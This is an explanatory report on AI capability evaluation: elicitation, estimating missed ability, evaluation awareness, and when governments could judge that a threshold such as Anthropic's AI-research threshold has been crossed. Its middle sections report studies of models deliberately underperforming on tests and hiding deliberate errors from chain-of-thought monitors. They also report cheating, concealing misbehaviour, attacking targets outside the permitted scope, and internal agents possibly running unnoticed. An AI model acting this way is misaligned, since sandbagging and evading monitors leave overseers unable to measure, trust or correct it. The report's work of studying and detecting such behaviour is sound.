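Under METR's elicitation guidelines, testers first divide the tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the set-up, and a test set, which they save for the final measurement. Without this split, they might only find prompts and tools that suit the particular tasks they worked on.

Suppose a team improves its agent until it solves 70% of the development tasks, but the agent solves only 45% of the test tasks. METR treats a large gap like this as a sign of overfitting and suggests also testing a less specialised version of the agent. If that version solves 50% of the test tasks, the extra tuning has lowered the score, and 45% understates what the model can do.

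Testers then read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it on the development tasks, or treat it as spurious |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then accept any failures that remain |

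Testers can stop improving the agent once they have dealt with the spurious failures and at least the five most important causes of other failures. An outside reviewer can check the records to see whether the testers followed the procedure. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the team can find an ability known to be there.

Judgement still plays a large part. If testers wrongly classify a real failure as spurious and count the run as a success, the score will be too high. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published its guidelines, and it described the guidelines as informed guesses.

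METR (2024) also published a protocol that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars. It recommends spending at least twice as much on computation for each task as a person would be paid to do it. For an eight-hour task at $100 an hour, that is $1,600, compared with an average of about $10 per run in AISI's larger-budget hacking tests. The protocol also requires repeated runs if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold. Testers who stop as soon as the result looks safe must correct for the possibility that the result was luck.

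AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses on making results comparable between teams. AISI's researchers choose a baseline and a method of analysis, run a pilot study, and report failed ideas as well as successful ones. They also consider who might misuse the model, since an attacker with little skill or computing power could not use every elicitation method.

Researchers who compare models should put equal effort into each. METR acknowledges that it designed most of its 2024 improvements for GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have exaggerated the difference between the two. AISI fixes the budget for its time-horizon estimates at 2.5 million tokens, which ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* says is meant to keep results comparable. Tests of whether a model has passed a threshold should not be limited to a standard budget, because an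 attacker has no reason to stop there. A report should therefore give both the result at a standard budget and the best result the testers could get, along with the resources each one took.

### Estimating what the testers missed

Testers can run a model at several levels of effort and plot its score at each. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the model can probably do better.

How performance changes with the number of tokens used varies greatly between tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a report on a joint testing exercise, found that progress slowed after 150,000 tokens, and that 5 million tokens gave almost no benefit over 2.5 million.

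The successes in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) came mainly from one set of short hacking exercises, and the models did not use the extra tokens to solve harder ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes much longer attacks, including one with 32 steps on a simulated company network. On these attacks, scores rose by similar amounts each time the token budget grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

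In an invented example, a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 60% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its testers get these results:

| Tokens per task | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 26% | 31% | 35% | 38% |

The testers think a serious attacker could afford 128 million tokens per task, which is three more doublings. The doublings so far added 6, 5, 4 and 3 points. If the gains keep shrinking at this rate, the next three doublings will add 2, 1 and 0 points. If the gains stop shrinking, each doubling will add another 3 points.

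The testers also need a margin for improvements that nobody has found yet. Suppose that better prompts and scaffolds added 8 points to the company's earlier models in the year after their release. Chance matters too. With 200 tasks and one attempt at each, the true success rate could plausibly be about 6 points above the measured one (1.645 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.056). Adding everything together gives:

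| | Gains keep shrinking | Gains stay at 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 38% | 38% |
| Larger budget | +3 | +9 |
| Later improvements | +8 | +8 |
| Chance | +6 | +6 |
| **Upper estimate** | **55%** | **61%** |

The measured score is 22 points below the threshold, but the upper estimate could be on either side of it. The testers could partly settle this by paying for some runs with 128 million tokens. They can't test improvements that don't exist yet, so the 8-point margin will remain a forecast. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an early attempt to predict such improvements, includes a warning that it contains a lot of guesswork.

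Another way to estimate the gap is to look at tasks that developers have already trained the model to do well. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests assuming that a model could do as well on messy, hard-to-check tasks as it does on the kinds of task used in its reinforcement learning. If it completed 80% of automatically checked programming problems but only 45% of comparable messy ones, the testers would allow for a gap of 35 percentage points. This is a cautious assumption about the messy tasks, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much better the model could become at the programming problems.

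Even a flat curve would not prove that the testers had found all of a model's ability, because it shows only that more of the same method doesn't help. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, extra demonstrations from a weak model stopped improving performance well below the known ability, while a few good ones often recovered nearly all of it. A curve can also be flat before it rises. When Le and colleagues gradually changed the internal activity of one locked model, its accuracy stayed low until they were about 60% of the way to the correct value, then rose sharply. A tester who stopped halfway might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

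The best way to check a margin is against later results. METR recommends asking another team to try to beat the original result and comparing later scores with the testers' predictions. If several models exceed their upper estimates within a year, the company should use a larger margin for the next model.

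## What if a system behaves differently because it is being tested?

When testers estimate how much ability they have missed, they usually assume that the model was doing its best. That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Three things are easy to confuse here:

- **Evaluation awareness:** the model recognises that someone is testing it.
- **Better behaviour under test:** the model follows rules during a test that it would break in ordinary use.
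- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately scores lower than it could.

A model that behaves better when tested distorts measures of propensity, or how it usually behaves, just as a driver who slows down for a speed camera makes the camera a poor guide to how they usually drive. Only sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, directly biases measures of capability. A model that behaves better under test may also lower its score by refusing dangerous questions, but testers can see and count refusals, whereas a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

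Evaluation awareness doesn't change a score by itself, but it makes sandbagging harder to rule out. To sandbag, a model that can't tell tests from real work would have to do badly at both, and its customers would notice. A model that can tell them apart could score low on tests and still do much better in real work. A model could also sandbag without this awareness, for example by giving wrong answers to every question about pathogens, whoever asked.

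### How well can models recognise a test?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell when they are being tested. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

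The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The best models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

This measure depends only on the order of the ratings. That helps because asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it more suspicious of every conversation. Suppose a model would rate a test transcript 0.6 and a real one 0.4, and the question adds 0.2 to both. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model now wrongly labels the real transcript a test, but it still rates the test transcript higher.

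Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families.

They also found two faults in the earlier method. First, Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions to suit one model, GPT-4.1, which understated other models' scores by up to 0.08. Second, every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so part of what looked like test recognition was a reaction to writing style.

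A model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. When asked about the likely motive behind transcripts from a software benchmark and from GDPval, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that they came from a test.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test without being asked. That holds only if the models answer honestly, because a model that deliberately underperforms on other tests could do the same on this one.

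### How often do models mention it?

Evaluators can also look for unprompted remarks about testing in a model's written chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives results from two settings. In the first, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models chances to mislead people or sabotage work. In the second, OpenAI simulated ordinary coding tasks from its own staff.

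| Setting | Model | Share of runs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reports significantly more remarks of this kind from Claude Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that models can recognise a test without writing it down, so all these figures are lower bounds on awareness.

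Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. The same paper describes how Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way because the model mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation.

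A system may also behave worse in a test than it would outside one. In simulated hacking exercises, AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and that it often considered whether it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the result is weak evidence of what it would do outside a test. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that it is in a test is only limited reassurance.

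### Does underperformance arise without instructions?

The first well-known demonstration of sandbagging used explicit instructions. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told models to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the models then failed questions that they readily answered under other instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that they could do this while keeping their general performance intact. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment did not show that they would choose to sandbag.

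Later researchers gave a model a reason to underperform instead of instructing it to. In one study described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, they told the model that its goal was to advance mathematical research, and that its developer would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning included a statement that it needed to underperform.

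In a related test, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when the prompt simply gave it a goal, and in 21% when the prompt strongly emphasised the goal. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 did so in 93% of runs even without the emphasis. This complicates evaluation, because evaluators often use low-refusal versions of a model to measure dangerous abilities.

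Ordinary training seems to push models mostly towards high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. Later versions reasoned more about how someone would grade them, but they rarely recognised a test and then knowingly chose against the grader's stated preference. GPT-5.5 did this markedly more often, though only when the user's message contained the information about the grader.

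None of these studies shows a model sandbagging on a real pre-release test for reasons of its own. A model could still hide ability without planning to. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers might cause this by accident. For example, a model trained to stop refusing openly, but not to answer properly, might give poor answers where it used to refuse. They also mention a developer who deliberately trains a model to fail dangerous-capability tests.

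### How evaluators check

Sandbagging is hard to prove because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, it is underperformance relative to an ability that the tester may not know. Testers can instead give a model the same questions twice, once as ordinary work and once as a dangerous-capability test, and compare the scores. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of data-analysis questions correctly when they seem to come from a customer, but 55% when it is told that high scorers will lose some of their abilities. The 25-point difference is strong evidence of sandbagging, even if the model's true ability is above 80%. Equal scores would not rule out sandbagging, because the model may not have believed the descriptions.

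Psychologists use a different check for patients who may be faking memory loss. They look for multiple-choice scores well below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as chance, which is about 25 on 100 questions with four options each. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, so the person probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform did not show this below-chance pattern, so a score at or above chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

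When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it looked for direct evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI review of the model's written reasoning helped it conclude that this was unlikely. The same review found many cases of cheating, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding everything its developer would dislike. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

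METR had some reason to trust the models' written reasoning. In separate research, it gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always showed the clue's influence. Complicated scheming should therefore appear in the written reasoning, but a simple decision to answer wrongly might not.

Training offers a way to check for sandbagging that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The experiments by Taylor and colleagues showed that one correct example from the right task can restore a sandbagging model's full score. Working out which of their models were sandbagging was much harder. Before it could use training, the investigating team classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. With training it classified two correctly, which is still worse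 than guessing. This was partly because training sometimes improved the honest models too.

Failing to identify sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, matters less for measuring capability than it seems. If a company has good examples to train the model on, it can use the score after training to judge whether the model can pass a dangerous threshold, whatever the reason for the earlier low score. The company would still need to identify sandbagging to decide whether to trust the model with other work.

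### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

METR's check relied on reasoning models writing out their thinking openly in a chain of thought, which developers have tried to preserve. If developers reward only a model's final results and never its chain of thought, training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations described reading the chain of thought as a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour.

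Pachocki, one of that paper's co-authors, has since become less confident. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

1. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
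3. Better pretraining lets models do more without writing any reasoning at all.

The second change was abrupt. OpenAI had earlier published an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI tests this control by asking models to reason in an unusual way, such as in only lowercase letters. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

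The third change was also large. AISI measured each model's time horizon on mathematics problems when the model wrote no reasoning. It was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. Its authors had previously expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

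To test how this affects sandbagging, OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. Each model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

A monitor that catches only a small share of deliberate errors could still expose a model that makes many of them. If Astra got 60 questions wrong on purpose and the monitor caught a tenth, the monitor would flag six, which might be enough if false alarms were rare. But on programming tasks, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

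A monitor that finds no sandbagging provides little evidence that a model isn't sandbagging if it would miss most models that are. Suppose testers think there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, and their monitor, which never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. If the monitor would catch 90% of sandbagging models, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If it would catch only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

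OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. When Astra knew about the monitor but was not told to evade it, it did not hide its errors in the sandbagging test on dangerous knowledge, though it did become less open in another test. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal its reasoning on a task that required it to reason in writing, so METR's approach may still work for complicated plans.

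### Tests that resemble real use

A model can't deliberately do worse on tests alone if it can't tell them from ordinary work. OpenAI tried to build such a test by simulating coding work. The company took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, removed the last step of each conversation, and had the new model produce that step. Another AI model imitated the responses of the software tools.

OpenAI then asked a judge model to pick the real version from each pair. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% that would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much less often here than in Apollo's scenarios, but still more than ten times as often as models had in the original work.

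This method measures behaviour better than it measures dangerous ability. OpenAI's staff rarely ask for help with biological weapons, so a realistic sample of their work offers few chances to test a model's knowledge of them. Still, if a model repairs difficult security faults in simulated staff work but fails easier ones in a hacking test, testers have good reason to distrust the test score.

### Is deliberate underperformance worth worrying about?

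A sceptic can point out that almost all the evidence for sandbagging comes from models that researchers instructed, trained or gave a motive to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* takes its title from the search for language in apes, where researchers sometimes read too much into the animals' behaviour. Evaluators who have looked for sandbagging in real models have mostly not found it. METR judged it unlikely in GPT-5, and Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring found none.

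Ordinary under-elicitation, by contrast, is common and has a large effect, as AISI's tests with bigger token budgets showed. A testing team with limited money would probably find more missing ability by paying for more tokens and better scaffolds than by searching for sandbagging.

The sceptic is probably right about the models tested so far. But the lack of observed cases is reassuring only if evaluators could expect to notice them, and OpenAI's results make that less certain. METR raised a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR saw it as a good sign that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

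GPT-6 Astra now fits that description uncomfortably well. It misbehaves less than Sol, mentions tests more often and reveals less in its reasoning. Better training may explain the improvement. When OpenAI looked only at simulated tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But either model may have recognized a test without mentioning it, so this check can't settle whether better training is the explanation.

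Sandbagging would also be harder to allow for than ordinary under-elicitation. A low token budget affects harmless and dangerous tasks alike, and testers can estimate the loss by raising the budget. A sandbagging model might score lower only on tests that could trigger restrictions, however large the budget. A safety margin based on earlier models would not cover this loss if those models had not sandbagged. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

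## When could a government know that a threshold has been crossed?

A government can rarely be certain that an AI system has passed a capability threshold. A low score may come from a weak test or a model that deliberately underperformed, and a high score may come from cheating. Companies keep training new models while officials try to determine what explains a score. Officials therefore have to act on a probability. They may restrict AI when no system has reached the threshold, which needlessly delays useful products and research, or fail to restrict it when one already has.

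### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that a system has crossed the threshold, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if no system has crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_F. Waiting is a mistake only if one has, so its expected cost is *p* × c_M. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

**(1 − p) × c_F < p × c_M, which rearranges to p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)**

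If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/10, and the government should act once the probability of a crossing passes 10%. Most of its alarms near that level would be false, but they would do less harm in total than the occasional miss it avoids. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should wait until a crossing is more likely than not.

Under the rule, whether a negative test result justifies waiting also depends on how often the test misses models that have crossed the threshold. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed it. Their test never raises a false alarm, but it misses 40% of the models that have crossed. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 15%, and a government with a 10% limit should still act. If better elicitation cut the miss rate to 10%, the same result would lower the probability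 to about 4%, and the government could wait.

The simple rule assumes that a restriction prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction *e*, the condition becomes *p* > c_F / (c_F + *e* × c_M). For example, if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm and a restriction prevents a third of the harm, the government should wait until the probability exceeds 25%.

It also treats the decision as final, although officials can reconsider it next month. Waiting then risks only the extra harm from one month's delay, which may be small, while acting imposes only one month's restriction. But some harms can't be undone, and governments don't always lift restrictions when they should.

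### How late would action come?

A simple model shows how far AI could advance before a government responded. Suppose that the time horizon of the best systems doubles every *d* months, that tests understate it by *g* doublings, and that testing and deciding take *L* months. The measured horizon reaches the threshold *g* × *d* months after the real one does, and the government acts *L* months after that:

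**Delay = g·d + L**

**Overshoot = 2^((g·d + L)/d) = 2^(g + L/d)**

The overshoot is the real horizon at the moment of action, divided by the threshold. An error of two doublings is plausible, since a larger token budget alone added 2.6 doublings to one model's horizon in AISI's hacking tests. With *g* = 2 and *L* = 8, the results for the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the older one of 7 months are:

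| Doubling time | Delay from weak tests | Testing and deciding | Total delay | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 8 months | About 15 months | About 19-fold |
| 7 months | 14 months | 8 months | 22 months | About 9-fold |

If the threshold were a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, then by the time the government acted, systems could do tasks of about 19 working weeks at the faster rate of progress and 9 at the slower one. Faster progress shortens the delay between crossing the threshold and acting, because the measured horizon reaches the threshold sooner, but the horizon also doubles more times during the months of testing and deciding.

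The growth rate also affects which improvement helps more. At the faster rate, cutting four months from *L* would reduce the overshoot to 8.6-fold, slightly less than the 9.3-fold from removing one doubling of test error. At the slower rate, removing the test error would help more, reducing the overshoot to 4.4-fold, compared with 5.9-fold from cutting four months from *L*.

The least secure assumption is a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, *d* will shrink. If *d* were 1.8 months, the delay would be under a year but the overshoot would be 87-fold. Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that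 a shortage of computation for experiments has not slowed progress yet but could later.

The test error can change too. Newer AI models gain more from large token budgets, so *g* may rise if testers keep their budgets fixed, but it may fall if they improve their methods. The model also leaves out random error. With a confidence interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, a test result could exceed 40 hours by chance long before the system's true capability did.

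Finally, the overshoot measures task length, not danger. A 19-fold longer horizon could bring a new kind of threat or merely longer programming jobs.

### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research illustrates these problems. It is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that either of two developments would meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before.

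The second route requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

The company's public position changed within about three months:

| Date (2026) | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
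| 2 November | First amendment to its share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

The last two entries are compatible because the safety report covers one model, while Anthropic based the later decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

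Between the two amendments, on 5 November, METR published its own assessment. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their estimates compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

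| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, with the redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, and that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. This matters because the policy's comparison includes the company's fastest extended progress without much help from AI.

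METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is right, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. The post also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers:

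1. Capability grows through both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computation is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
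3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

If Cotra is right, researchers' productivity would rise several-fold before progress doubled, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to write can still wait weeks for a training run. A government that watches only the pace of capability would therefore notice the productivity gains late. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR considered this very loose evidence.

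### What outsiders could check

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that acceleration was below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic considered a true value above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

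METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. "Plausible but less likely than not" could easily mean a probability of 20% or 30%. A government willing to act at a probability of 10% would have acted on the private report, but it might have done nothing after reading the public one.

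METR's review appeared 3.7 months after 15 July, long enough for the time horizon to double once at the recent rate. Any government decision would have come later.

By mid-November, outsiders could check some parts of the case but not others:

| Question | What outsiders had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | Scores for released models, METR's estimates | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
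| Is AI the cause? | METR's 80% guess, staff polls | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Will it continue? | Anthropic's statement that it expects so | Its forecasts for future models and details of bottlenecks |
| How does Anthropic divide its computation between capabilities and safety? | Nothing verified | A check that Anthropic cancelled midway |

The third row is the most serious because Anthropic's decision depends on it. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

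Unreleased models also changed the answer to the first question. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could conclude that there was one jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that conclusion hard to defend, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Even METR worked from scores and records and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

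A rule that requires tests only before public release would miss this period of internal use. METR warned in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that pre-release testing was inadequate for managing risk. In its June 2026 progress report, METR said it had gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents used inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. If outsiders first learn about a model three months after staff start using it, adding those months to *L* raises the 19-fold overshoot to 33-fold.

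METR took no payment for the assessment and kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could respond only by disclosing that Anthropic had made redactions, and METR acknowledged that criticising them could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports similar questions about independence after Anthropic gave METR's researchers wider access in October.

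Anthropic has a reasonable argument for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could show other companies how to go faster. If so, full publication might increase the danger the threshold is meant to detect. That risk doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a government, which could review it in confidence.

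### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this problem with most risks from advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

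The decision rule describes the same two mistakes as the dilemma, but the dilemma shows that the first can do more harm than delaying progress by months, because a useless measure may also take the place of a better one. This is why the fraction *e* matters as much as the probability.

In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, calls the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". Another reaction published by AAP, from India's point of view, welcomes "if-then" commitments, in which developers promise particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular ability, but warns that there are few quantitative benchmarks. Deciding on the safeguards in advance can shorten *L*, but someone still has to establish that the model has reached that ability.

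### Margins, forecasts and the burden of proof

One response is to set the trigger below the level that worries officials. In the timing model, a government that wants to act at the right moment has to divide the threshold by the expected overshoot. For a 40-hour threshold, it would start its process when the measured horizon reached 2.1 hours at the faster growth rate, or 4.5 hours at the slower one.

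Such a large margin can make the government act too early if the assumptions are wrong. If it set the trigger at 2.1 hours, but the tests turned out to be accurate and the horizon doubled every 7 months, it would act nearly 22 months before any system reached 40 hours. Evaluators' own margins for missed ability can reduce this error, but they can't be used to predict the growth rate.

Acting on forecasts deals with the delay more directly, because officials can begin before the measured score reaches the trigger. Anthropic has good reason to let expectations count. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If a company with full access to its own data recognises acceleration late, a government that relies on published scores will probably recognise it even later.

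Forecasts have not been very accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons also soon looked too low. These errors were all underestimates, but the prediction that growth would soon slow shows that informed people can disagree about whether growth will speed up or slow down. Over eight months, a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 4.7-fold. A forecast should therefore state a range, and officials should later compare it with the results to decide how much weight to give the next one.

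A government could also shift the burden of proof, so that a developer has to show that its model is probably below the threshold before continuing. At present, developers can usually continue when the evidence is uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Development could continue anyway. If the burden of proof had been on Anthropic, it would have had to produce a better argument first, and redacting the best evidence would have weakened its case.

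In one respect the developer should carry this burden, since it has the models, the data and the staff who understand them. But no test can directly prove an upper limit on ability. If the government demanded a probability below 1% that a model had crossed the threshold, perhaps no advanced model could pass, and the rule would become a ban without open debate. A more achievable standard would be to show that a well-funded team, with the weights and a stated budget, had failed to reach the threshold.

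Developers would also choose which evidence to present, so the government would need its own experts and the power to see what developers left out. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give elected officials the redacted material without revealing it to rival companies, but the officials would still need people who could interpret it. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are uncertain about it.

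### The case for waiting

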